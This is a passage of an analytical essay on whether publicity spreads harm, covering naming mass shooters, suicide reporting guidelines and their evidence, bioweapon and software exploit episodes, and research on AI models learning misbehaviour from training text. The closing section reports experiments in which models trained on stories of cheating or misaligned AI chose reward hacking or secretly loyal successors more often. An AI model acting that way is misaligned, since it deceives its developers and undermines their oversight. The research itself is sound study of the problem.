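*No Name, No Face, No Nothing* (Haynes, 2022), a student thesis by a witness to a 2021 attack in Colorado, summarises a 2017 survey of more than 1,300 American newspaper journalists. On average, they were ambivalent about whether coverage leads to copying and strongly supported publishing attackers' names and photographs. Those who had reported on a mass shooting were more supportive of fuller coverage.

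Al Tompkins of Poynter argues that reporting on an attacker is different from glorifying one. He told the Center for Journalism Ethics, in *When coverage is what they want*, that nearly every mass shooter of the past 20 years left evidence that somebody could have acted on, and that reporters find it only by investigating the person. This is a strong objection to ignoring attackers but a weak one to withholding their names, since the Lankford and Madfis rule permits the investigation. But Hrach worries that a report without the name may also leave out the attacker's background and motive, though he did not measure whether this happens.

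James Alan Fox told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that naming attackers is not the problem. In the 2021 study of news coverage, he and his co-authors argued that an attacker's name and photograph are newsworthy, and that endless public discussion of mass shootings may influence would-be attackers more than reports of any one event do.

Some newsrooms have settled on a compromise. The *New York Times* publishes attackers' names and sometimes their photographs, but it does not show them holding weapons or quote their manifestos. According to NBCU Academy's *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Mass Shootings*, NBC has stopped repeating names unnecessarily but still reports where an attacker got the gun and who knew of the danger. McBride points out that editors apply such policies inconsistently. After the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, even anchors who had vowed not to name attackers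 did so prominently because the motive was terrorism, although terrorists also want publicity.

### Whether withholding names prevents attacks

Nobody appears to have tested whether naming attackers less often reduces attacks. Hrach says he cannot tell from his data, and Haynes found no clear causal evidence linking traditional news coverage to copycats. Jetter and Walker come closest, but they measured the amount of coverage shootings received, not whether it named the attackers.

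Testing whether withholding attackers' names prevents shootings would be very difficult. The United States has about five public mass shootings a year. If withholding names cut that to four, researchers would need about 35 years of data before the change and 35 after it to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. Copycats also act an average of eight years after the attackers they imitate, so many of today's copycats would be imitating people who became famous before their local newspaper changed its policy. And because naming declined gradually across the country, there is no clear comparison group of places where it did not decline.

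Attackers' names can be withheld for survivors' sake as well as to prevent attacks. Nieman Reports' *Journalists Can Do Better Covering Mass Shootings* describes a survey of more than 165 survivors from 48 American communities, in which 47% of those who had dealt with the media found the experience exploitative. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Recommended Practices for Media Outlets Working with Mass Shooting Survivors* (2025), which bases its advice on survivors' experiences, suggests that outlets consider leaving the attacker's name and image out of stories about survivors. Leaving them out removes very little information from those stories, so a modest benefit to survivors is reason enough to do it.

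### Online communities that admire attackers

Newsroom rules have little influence on people who find their role models online. For more than two years before the Sandy Hook attack, the attacker took part in a forum whose members idolised earlier killers. Lankford and Madfis expect names to leak onto such sites, but argue that fame-seekers want national recognition and would not be satisfied by a few admirers. The Sandy Hook attacker's posts give this argument some support, because they compared how much press attention different attacks had received.

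The argument for not naming attackers is weaker when they mainly want the approval of an online group. The Christchurch attacker broadcast the killings live and posted an account of his motives. Within five months, a man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, had cited him as an inspiration in a statement posted to a message board. Lankford (2024) studied the Christchurch attacker and seven copycats and found that they had similar ideologies, were socially isolated and treated violence as a game. Their social needs seemed to be a major motive, and they attacked only after gaming and online extremism had failed to meet those needs.

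de Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025) found only a small number of copycat cases in their international study, but warned that the internet and the media are helping such attacks to spread across borders. They also found that countries with more of these cases produce role models of their own. Silva has said that copycats depend almost entirely on news coverage and social media for information about the attackers they admire. If social media becomes the larger of the two sources, the decision about what to withhold will lie increasingly with the companies that host the posts and videos.

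## Suicide reporting guidelines and the studies that test them

Most national guidelines on covering suicide resemble *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization (WHO) produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. WHO's first version, published in 2000, focused mostly on avoiding harm. The 2008, 2017 and 2023 editions gave more space to stories of people who came through a crisis. An Australian study, *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide*, describes guidelines around the world as largely consistent.

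### The 14 recommendations

Six of WHO and IASP's 14 recommendations are things journalists should do. They should give accurate information about where to find help, teach readers the facts about suicide and its prevention, and report how people have coped with stress or suicidal thoughts. They should take particular care when covering celebrity suicides and when interviewing bereaved relatives or people who have been suicidal. They should also recognise that covering suicide may affect them personally.

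The other eight are things to avoid. Journalists should not report the method, the location or the contents of a suicide note, or use photographs, recordings or social media links. They also should not make a suicide the top story or repeat it unduly, write a sensational headline, romanticise suicide or present it as a solution to problems, or reduce a death to one cause.

The evidence for the 14 recommendations is uneven. Population studies support the advice on celebrities and methods, and small trials support the advice on coping stories. The advice against blaming a suicide on a single cause depends more on reasoning. A reader in debt who reads that debt "made" someone kill himself may come to see suicide as a normal response to debt.

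Samaritans, a British charity with a free 24-hour helpline (116 123), covers much the same ground in its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026). It adds advice for online publishing, such as keeping comment sections closed, avoiding links to earlier suicide stories and thinking carefully before sending a push notification. It also warns reporters that witnesses at inquests, the public hearings into sudden deaths, may describe a method in more detail than the public needs. It recommends looking at statistics for three or more years together, because a single year's figure can depart from the trend.

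Guidelines sometimes disagree where there is little evidence. Samaritans says a warning at the start of an article can help vulnerable readers decide whether to continue. A New Zealand guide, *Safely reporting about suicide* (2025), quotes IASP specialists who say that current evidence does not suggest such warnings work. The New Zealand guide also tells journalists to report suicide rates instead of numbers, while IASP tells coroners and police to do the opposite because many people do not understand rates.

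### Advice on new methods

Samaritans and IASP publish separate advice on new or unusual methods, because in parts of East Asia a once-rare method became common after heavy news coverage. Samaritans' *Guidance for reporting suicides involving novel methods* tells journalists not to name such a method. It advises them to use a general word that will not lead to harmful details in an online search, and not to name websites where a person found information or supplies.

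In *Best Practices for Medico-Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media*, Reidenberg, Sinyor and Niederkrotenthaler advise police, coroners and health officials who give reporters facts not to call a suicide method novel, because the word creates intrigue. They also advise against saying that a method is "spreading" or "going viral", because this can increase interest in it, make it seem more effective and become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They recommend that officials not be the first to mention the method, since a reporter may take that as a sign that it is important and put it in the headline.

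This advice applies to well-meant warnings as much as to lurid reports, since both tell vulnerable people that others have chosen the method. But without any coverage, doctors, shopkeepers and parents may not hear of a danger they could help to prevent, and neither document explains how to tell them. Samaritans credits responsible reporting with keeping deaths by new methods rare in the United Kingdom. That is plausible, but a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of reporting from other differences between them.

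### Voluntary rules, press codes and law

Journalists can ignore most of this advice without penalty. Samaritans calls its guidelines advisory and "in no way intended to limit press freedom". Some press councils, including those of Germany and Austria, have added suicide to their codes of conduct. In Britain, the guidance on suicide in the Editors' Code of Practice was updated in 2006 and 2015, according to Luce (2020). The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) hears complaints under the code against the newspapers and magazines it regulates.

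The code's clause on suicide restricts only excessive detail about the method. IPSO's *Reporting on Suicide* gives examples of rulings under the clause. In 2018, two local papers reported the same woman's death by a little-known method, and both identified what she had used. IPSO upheld the complaint against the paper that also gave the quantity and preparation, and rejected the complaint against the other. In 2020, it cleared a website that had named the cause of death found by the coroner, because the article left out details that would help someone copy it. Under the advice Samaritans issued in 2023, none of the three should have named the method.

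IPSO acknowledges that research cannot measure how much risk each detail adds. It therefore asks editors to consider whether a detail is necessary to explain the events. It encourages them to print helplines and avoid language that romanticises suicide, but the code does not require either.

New Zealand goes much further. Section 71 of its Coroners Act 2006 makes it illegal to publish the method of a suspected suicide, or any detail that might suggest the method, without an exemption from the chief coroner. Until the coroner has ruled, a journalist can call the death only a "suspected suicide". The restrictions also cover social media posts, correspondence, and foreign stories that New Zealand media republish.

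There is little evidence on whether legally binding rules make reporting safer. The largest review of guidelines found no eligible studies from New Zealand or Britain.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In a meta-analysis published in February 2026, Scotti Requena and colleagues found 15 studies, from 11 countries, that compared reporting or suicides before and after a guideline came out. Twelve measured only reporting, one measured only suicides, and two measured both.

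The team measured adherence to each recommendation as the share of news items that followed it, then divided the share after the guideline by the share before. A ratio above 1 means that adherence improved.

| Recommendation | Studies | Adherence after ÷ before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
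| Do not reduce a suicide to one cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Take care over celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) |
| Leave out the location | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Do not sensationalise or normalise suicide | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
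| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) |
| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Do not make suicide the top story | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Leave out the contents of suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

(The abstract gives the number of studies for the single-cause item as zero, which is a misprint for ten. No study measured the recommendation about journalists' own wellbeing.)

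Reporting clearly improved on the first two items, but the improvement on single causes is less certain. By a rough calculation from the intervals, only the first two results would remain significant after correcting for testing 13 items. The single-cause results also showed signs of publication bias.

The ratios are hard to compare with each other, because compliance can't rise much on an item that most articles already follow. For example, *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* (Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of newspaper articles in the state of Tamil Nadu that left out the method rose from 7.3% in 2016 to 13.5% in 2023. That is a ratio of 1.85, though 86.5% of articles still gave the method in 2023. Over the same period, the share that left out the contents of a suicide note fell from 90.5% to 85.9%, a ratio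 of 0.95.

For suicides, the pooled ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which includes no change. The three studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 98.6%), so their average means little. The original analyses adjusted for underlying trends, but the pooled figure appears to compare unadjusted yearly rates, and the Austrian study alone spans 35 years. Anything else that changed the suicide rate in that time could have affected the result.

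All 15 were before-and-after studies, so other changes in journalism could explain the improvements. Coders also had to make subjective judgments, such as whether an article "oversimplifies" a death, and no team reported using any of the standard scoring systems for this. When a study had measured reporting several times after a guideline, Scotti Requena and colleagues used only the first measurement, so their results provide little evidence about whether improvements last. An earlier American study found that some did not, as sensational headlines and speculation about causes returned to their old level.

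Several members of the team were reviewing their own studies, including at least two of the three on suicides. They disclose this, and two people extracted the data independently, but outsiders might have interpreted the same results less favorably. The paper concludes that guidelines cause no harm and probably help by improving reporting. The claim of no harm is reasonable, since it is hard to see how leaving the method out of a story could kill anyone, but it rests more on that reasoning than on the figures for deaths.

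### Austria after 1987

Most of the evidence that guidelines save lives comes from Austria. In the 1980s, Viennese newspapers ran dramatic coverage of suicides on the city's subway, and in mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and ran a campaign to explain them to the press. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) reports that subway suicides fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second. A second study found a 75% drop that lasted five years.

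Chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall. If each of the 22 deaths had been equally likely to happen in either half of the year, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. But the association acted when the numbers were unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall on their own. The low numbers afterwards are consistent with either a lasting change in coverage or the end of a cluster. Nobody systematically measured the coverage, so the claim that newspapers had improved rests on the researchers' own impression.

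The national figures are more informative. Belur and colleagues cite an estimate of 81 fewer suicides a year in Austria after the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues add that the fall was clearest in regions where newspapers worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. A national cause, such as better treatment for depression, would be more likely to reduce suicides everywhere. The cooperating regions may have differed in other ways, such as their health services, but this regional pattern is still the best evidence that guidelines prevent deaths.

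### Two Canadian evaluations

*Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* examined 988 articles from 12 major publications between 2002 and 2015, before and after the Canadian Psychiatric Association issued guidelines in 2009. Ten potentially harmful features became less common, including front-page placement, single-cause explanations and descriptions of methods. Messages of hope became four times as common. The number of suicides in Ontario did not measurably change in response, and the researchers suggested that the association might not have promoted the guidelines widely enough.

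The next attempt put more effort into promotion, with suicide prevention experts working directly with Canadian journalists from 2015. *Changes in media reporting quality and suicides following national media engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues) compared 450 Toronto-area articles from the six years before this work began with 450 from the six years after. Reporting improved on every potentially protective feature and on many harmful ones. Suicides fell slightly, but the fall could easily have been chance (P = 0.12), and the later period included the first part of the pandemic.

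Even after these improvements, 55.2% of recent articles told the story of someone's death and only 3.6% told a story of survival. Canadian newspapers had removed some harmful details but still published few stories about coping, which might protect readers.

### Training for German newsrooms

*News for life*, by Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr, came closer to an experiment. In 2019 the team invited 63 German newsrooms to take online training built around a short video of an expert explaining responsible reporting. Twenty-two took part and 41 declined. The team then analysed 4,015 articles on suicide from December 2018 to March 2020 and found that about half included the method, the location or both.

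Articles with these details fell by about half immediately after each of two rounds of training. But that figure covers all 63 newsrooms, including those that declined the training, and the trained newsrooms did not improve significantly more than the others. Researchers using a simple before-and-after design would have credited the training with the whole fall. The 14 studies of reporting in the 2026 meta-analysis had no comparison group that could have revealed this mistake.

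Arendt and colleagues then noticed a possible benefit that they had not predicted. It concerned spikes, which were days on which unusually many articles gave a method or location. The newsrooms that took part in the training had 4 of the 13 spikes before it and 4 of the 19 after it, which the paper reports as a significant reduction (P = 0.019). That P value matches a comparison of the 4 spikes in trained newsrooms before the training with the 15 in untrained newsrooms after it, which does not test whether the training had an effect. A standard test of whether the trained newsrooms' share of spikes changed gives a P value of about 0.68, which is no evidence of an effect.

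The team compared suicides in the five German states where local newspapers had taken part with those in the other 11. Suicides rose in both groups, but by about 17 fewer over a year in the states with trained newsrooms. Arendt and colleagues call this estimate tentative, and another of their calculations casts doubt on it. In that calculation, the gap between the two groups widened by 32 suicides a month, or about 385 a year. Training in 22 newsrooms could hardly have had so large an effect. Something else was probably driving the two groups apart, and it could easily account for a difference of 17.

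There is better evidence that training can change what an individual writes. Arendt and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment in which journalism students wrote better suicide stories after seeing the guidelines, especially when an expert presented the guidelines on video. Working journalists face editors, deadlines and competitors, so the effect on them may be smaller.

### Newspapers in Tamil Nadu

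The Press Council of India adopted WHO's guidelines in 2019. Armstrong and colleagues compared suicide coverage in nine leading newspapers in Tamil Nadu in the second half of 2016 (1,681 articles) and the second half of 2023 (512 articles from randomly chosen days). The share of articles with contact details for a support service rose from 2.5% to 8.8%, and the share on the front page fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. But the share that gave a single cause for the suicide rose from 53.4% to 70.7%, and the share with a photograph of the suicidal person rose from 21.5% to 29.1%. Armstrong and colleagues say that Canada saw a similar rise in single-cause explanations, but the Ontario evaluation found a fall.

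Most of the improvement came from two English-language newspapers. At *The Hindu*, the share of suicide articles that mentioned the method fell from 85.7% to 14.3%. At the *New Indian Express* it fell from 90.0% to 31.3%, and three-quarters of the paper's articles in 2023 gave contact details for a support service, up from none. The 2023 percentages are based on only 14 articles at *The Hindu* and 32 at the *New Indian Express*, but chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. Together the two papers published 9% of that year's articles and about half of those that left out the method.

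Tamil-language newspapers showed almost no improvement. They publish most of the suicide stories, and only 18% of the state's people can read English. WHO's guidelines, the Press Council's announcement and an early national monitoring project were all in English, which may explain part of the difference.

The guidelines may not have been the main reason for the change at *The Hindu*. In 2018, before the Press Council acted, its staff told researchers that they were already thinking about changing their coverage. The paper had a long relationship with SNEHA, a suicide prevention charity in Chennai, and had run free advertisements to recruit its helpline volunteers. After the company's chairman was invited to a SNEHA event on media and suicide, the company decided to write its own policy.

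### Why journalists' involvement seems to help

A 2012 review by Bohanna and Wang found that guidelines worked better when media professionals took part throughout, and later results broadly agree. Australian journalists helped write and update their country's guidelines, and coverage there improved on items where other countries made little progress, such as care over celebrity suicides. In parts of Canada, some media professionals opposed the guidelines, and Scotti Requena and colleagues think this helps explain the weaker results there.

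Journalists who help write the rules can remove advice that would not work on a deadline. Arendt and colleagues asked professional journalists to criticise the first version of their training video, then remade it. An editor who has agreed to a policy can also apply it to every article, while a reporter who has only read a leaflet may have to argue with the headline writer. Media organisations often provide no training in covering suicide, Nieman Lab reports, so without support from senior staff many reporters have no guidance.

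But the newsrooms that cooperate may be those that would have improved anyway. This may be true of *The Hindu* and of the 22 German newsrooms that accepted training when 41 refused. Scotti Requena and colleagues had planned to test whether stronger promotion of the guidelines led to better results, but could not, because many studies did not record how the guidelines were promoted. So the idea that collaboration improves reporting is sensible but not settled by the data, and it rests partly on the team's own experience of working with journalists in Australia, Austria and Canada.

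### What journalists object to

Some journalists see the guidelines as a demand for silence, although WHO, IASP and Samaritans all want coverage to continue. In 2009, the year the Canadian guidelines came out, the *Globe and Mail* ran an article headlined "Burying the story won't stop suicide". *On the delicate topic of youth suicide journalists are faltering* (Undark, 2022), written by a reporter who has covered suicide for more than a decade, describes sensitive coverage as a public service and reports a psychologist's suggestion to write more about prevention programmes that work.

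A better-founded objection is that nobody has convincingly shown that guidelines reduce suicide. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Jane Stephens, a journalism lecturer, found little change in Australia's suicide statistics 25 years after the country introduced national guidelines. In England, the suicide rate in 2019 was the highest since 2000, even though the Editors' Code had covered the subject for years. Luce cites that rise as a reason for better reporting, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that the code had failed.

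National suicide rates are a poor test for either side, because even guidelines that work well would change them very little. Suppose a country has four widely reported celebrity suicides a year, and each raises suicides by 10% for a month. Together they add about 3.3% to the annual total. If guidelines prevented half of that increase, suicides would fall by about 1.7%, or roughly 110 lives a year in the United Kingdom. A change that small would be very hard to detect among the other factors that affect the rate, and it falls well within the pooled interval of 0.84 to 1.11.

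Journalists also argue that leaving out facts makes a report less accurate. The website that IPSO cleared in 2020 said it had to name the registered cause of death to record it correctly. Another newspaper, which had described part of a method that readers could easily copy at home, argued that the facts would end local rumours. IPSO accepted that reporting inquests is in the public interest but ruled this detail excessive. David Gunnell and Lucy Biddle of the University of Bristol take a stricter view and call accounts of the method unnecessary as well as harmful. Readers can usually learn what went wrong, and who might have prevented it, without knowing exactly how the person died. There are exceptions, such as when an inquest finds a dangerous product on open sale, but even then a general description of the product will often be enough.

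The press freedom objection applies most strongly to New Zealand, where a journalist needs an official's permission to publish a true statement about a death. Voluntary guidelines leave the decision to editors, who often ignore them. Utterson found in *Online media reporting of suicides* that 199 of 229 British online articles (87%) broke at least one of Samaritans' recommendations. That percentage makes compliance look worse than it was, because an article had to meet all nine of the study's criteria to pass. If articles met each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 87% would still fail at least one.

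### How researchers report their own findings

Some of the same experts have also addressed how researchers report suicide. Knipe, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible reporting of suicide during COVID-19*, pointed out that journalists often take their facts and style from scientific papers and press releases. They asked authors, reviewers, editors and university press offices to keep methods out of titles where possible, to avoid describing methods in detail anywhere, and not to present the pandemic as a single cause of suicide. They also advised against words such as "surge" and "tsunami", which had produced alarming headlines when there was no strong evidence that suicides had risen. They recommended that press releases list sources of help and include a story of someone who overcame a crisis. Knipe returned to the subject in a May 2026 commentary on careful and responsible reporting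 of research (Knipe, van Schalkwyk and Metcalfe, *Suicide prevention*).

The organisations that promote guidelines sometimes overstate the research. Samaritans says that suicides in the United States rose by 9.85% after Robin Williams's death compared with the same months of the previous year, but Fink and colleagues measured that increase against a forecast. IPSO cites the Vienna subway as an example of how restricting detail can reduce deaths, although nobody had systematically checked what the newspapers printed. Such errors give sceptical editors a reason to dismiss advice that is mostly sound.

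Following the advice also makes a paper harder for other researchers to find, because its title does not mention the method. This matters most when a new method is emerging and health officials need the evidence quickly. Knipe, Hawton and colleagues say they do not want to restrict the publication of findings. As a compromise, they suggest that when a paper has to mention a new method, the title should omit it and the text should not describe it in detail.

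## Evidence that publicity draws people to dangerous technology

The suicide guidelines are based on death records covering millions of people. Similar rules for dangerous capabilities should be based on at least some evidence that talking about a capability makes people pursue it. Most of that evidence is a few historical stories. Lewis and colleagues give the two best known, that the 1925 treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan to develop them and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Both claims are plausible, but Lewis and colleagues state them with more confidence than the evidence supports.

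Crawford and colleagues illustrate several kinds of biological information hazard with real events. For the most feared kind, in which a malicious person gets a new idea from published research, they give only an invented example about the water supply of an imaginary country.

### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970. In the early 1930s the Japanese army began a biological weapons programme in occupied Manchuria that killed thousands of people. In the usual account, an army doctor who campaigned for the programme reasoned that the Western powers would not have banned a weapon that did not work.

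The dates fit this account, but they also fit others. In the seven or so years between the treaty and the programme, the doctor toured Europe and the United States, and Japan occupied Manchuria, where the army could experiment on prisoners out of sight. German agents had tried to infect Allied livestock in the First World War, so an army doctor could have learned of the idea without the treaty. After the Second World War, Japanese officers told American investigators that they had feared Soviet sabotage, though they had an obvious motive to present the work as defensive.

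The doctor may well have used the ban to persuade his superiors to fund the programme, but he did not necessarily get the idea from it. The treaty probably made the programme easier to justify, and there is no good way to tell whether the army would have gone ahead without the treaty.

### Al-Qaeda and Western warnings

The evidence about al-Qaeda is better because it includes a private document from the time. After the Taliban lost Kabul in 2001, an American reporter bought a computer that members of the group had used. It contained an April 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told a colleague that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying publicly how easy the weapons were to make.

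This is close to a pure attention hazard, since the warnings he described contained no instructions. American officials were publicizing the danger at the time. In 1997, for example, the US defense secretary held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent could threaten a city.

But the surgeon's statement is hard to take literally. He was a trained doctor, and a Japanese religious group's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had made news around the world. The attack also prompted many of the official warnings, so the memo cannot show whether the warnings or the attack did more to interest al-Qaeda. He was also trying to persuade a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a useful argument. The memo shows that Western warnings were part of al-Qaeda's reasoning, but not that the group would have ignored these weapons without the warnings.

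The programme is not known to have produced a usable weapon. Crawford and colleagues note that a lack of technical knowledge has often held back biological weapons programmes, especially those of terrorists. In this case, publicity may have helped make the group want a weapon it lacked the skill to build.

### A smuggled rabbit virus

Crawford and colleagues also describe a case in which people did use a biological agent after a public debate about it. Australia had controlled rabbits with a virus that kills them, and organisations in New Zealand applied to do the same. The New Zealand government refused, but in 1997 the virus began to spread there anyway. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it on purpose.

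The refusal and the outbreak are documented, but the farmers' role is the authorities' conclusion. Publicity may not have created the wish to use the virus, since the farmers already wanted fewer rabbits and had seen a neighbouring country use it. Still, the case is a good example of how little a government's disapproval may matter once people have a motive, know that a method works and can get hold of it. Few people who read about a dangerous AI capability would have all three.

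Glamour may matter in some cases. Crawford and colleagues mention a biohacker, an amateur who experiments with biology, who injected himself with a substance meant to increase muscle growth. They think this probably encouraged others to take similar risks. The head of a biotechnology company later injected himself with an untested herpes treatment. If the biohacker did encourage others, this was closer to the copying in suicide research than to an attention hazard, because they had a person to imitate. But the later injection is weak evidence of his influence, since it only came after his, and the company already worked on such treatments.

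### The anthrax hoaxes of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Police and laboratories then received thousands of reports of suspicious powder. Some were hoaxes, including more than 500 fake anthrax letters that one man sent to abortion clinics.

The number of reports of suspicious powder is a poor measure of how many people copied the 2001 anthrax attacks. Before the attacks, hardly anyone would have called the police about spilled powder in a post room. Afterwards many people did, so reports would have jumped even without any hoaxes. The convictions and the threatening letters are better evidence that some people imitated the attacks. Hoaxers had already used anthrax threats in 1998 and 1999, so the 2001 attacks enlarged an existing practice.

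The hoaxers needed only an envelope and some harmless powder to cause the same kind of fear as the real letters. No comparable series of real anthrax letters followed, although news coverage had made it widely known that such letters could kill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, who would have known about anthrax without the news. He died before the case could go to trial.

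A widely reported claim that AI makes some weapon easier to build might similarly lead many more people to pretend to have the weapon than to try to make it. False threats still close buildings, frighten people and take up the time of the laboratories that would have to identify a real attack.

### News coverage and terrorist attacks

The best research on whether publicity leads to more terrorism relies on disasters that push the subject off the news, a method Jetter and Walker also used to study mass shootings. In a 2019 study of American television news coverage of al-Qaeda after the attacks of September 2001, Michael Jetter estimated that one extra minute about the group in a 30-minute programme led to roughly one more al-Qaeda attack in the following week.

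This design deals with the problem that attacks cause coverage as well as the reverse. An earlier study by the economists Bruno Frey and Dominic Rohner found that each helped to predict the other, but that alone cannot show what coverage causes. Jetter's estimate is large, but most attacks take more than a week to prepare, so the coverage probably did not inspire new plots. More likely, it led groups that already had weapons and plans to act sooner, in which case some of the extra attacks would have happened later anyway.

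The study also counts attacks by an existing organisation that already had weapons. It supports the idea that people who seek attention respond to getting it, but does not show that news of an unfamiliar technology leads anyone to take it up.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software gives much better data on attempts, because computers can record them. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found worrying bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. The PHP Foundation spent months quietly preparing large web hosts for a public fix.

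*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how news of the flaws got out on 20 October through an anonymous post, screenshots and a short video, which spread before people took them down. A security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October. The rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most details that would have helped people protect themselves. People spreading them kept recommending one settings change and left out the measure that would really have helped before the fix arrived.

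Exploitation attempts had started before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the fixes came out. Whittaker suggests that some skilled attackers had discovered the flaws independently or stolen details of them.

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports counts from the security firm's own network. The firm blocked 17 internet addresses that tried to use the flaws before their official publication on 21 October, and had seen 1,187 by the end of 25 October. About 130 new addresses appeared each day over the last three days, so roughly 800 must have appeared in the first two. This short burst followed by a lower, steady rate is much like the pattern that contagion researchers look for.

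But the 17 are not a baseline for what happened without publicity, because CrowdSec began blocking these requests only a few hours before the official publication, when the rumours were already a day old. The effect of the news also cannot be separated from the effect of technical information, because attackers could see from the fix what had been wrong, and people were sharing sample attack code on social media. A report that names a capability and leaves out the details would provide only the news.

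The attempts far outnumbered the successes. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), a specialist described much of the circulating attack code as useless outside a laboratory. On 26 October, the only confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By then, two security companies had withdrawn earlier reports of real victims.

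That picture changed after three days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that by 29 October one firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group that seemed to have developed its own version of the attack. Most of these break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, so they had already occurred when commentators were saying that no real victims were known. If firms that were actively searching took several days to find them, the absence of known cases after a report on a biological capability would be weak evidence that nobody had acted on it.

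Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking and attributes its absence to months of secret preparation, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. A day after the fixes came out, more than 41 million internet-facing services were still running affected versions, and about 1 million were running a fixed one. Some may have had other protection, but the difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the speed of the updates.

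The case is good evidence that publicity about a dangerous technical finding can bring a rush of attempts within hours, but weaker evidence that publicity creates attackers. Several firms linked the attempts to botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose operators constantly look for new ways to break into computers. The news gave these people a new target, and trying it took almost no effort, whereas attempting to build a biological weapon takes far more.

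### AI models as readers

A person who reads about a dangerous capability might try to use it. AI models also learn from such text, because developers train them on huge collections of writing that include news, science fiction and research on how AI might misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner wrote in 2025 about the risk that stories of misbehaving AI would make models misbehave, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. ("Misaligned" here means acting against the intentions or interests of the people the AI is supposed to serve.)

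Researchers can test directly whether descriptions of a behaviour make an AI model more likely to adopt it, which they can't do with suicide contagion, because they can choose all of a model's training text. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that described Claude as a system that cheats to get high scores, but did not demonstrate the cheating. The model cheated more. Standard training afterwards removed the most serious cheating.

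In a larger experiment a year later, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI, using lists of words. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AI systems behaving well.

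The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
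|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of misbehaviour raised misaligned choices only from 45% to 51% in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so neither figure indicates a strong preference. After the usual further training to make models helpful and safe, the model that had read the stories was less misaligned than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the stories only late in training, however, some of the harm lasted.

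Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but it is hard to interpret. The filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as stories about evil machines, and removing any of these could have caused the improvement. A model trained on almost no text about AI may also just answer such questions differently, without having better intentions.

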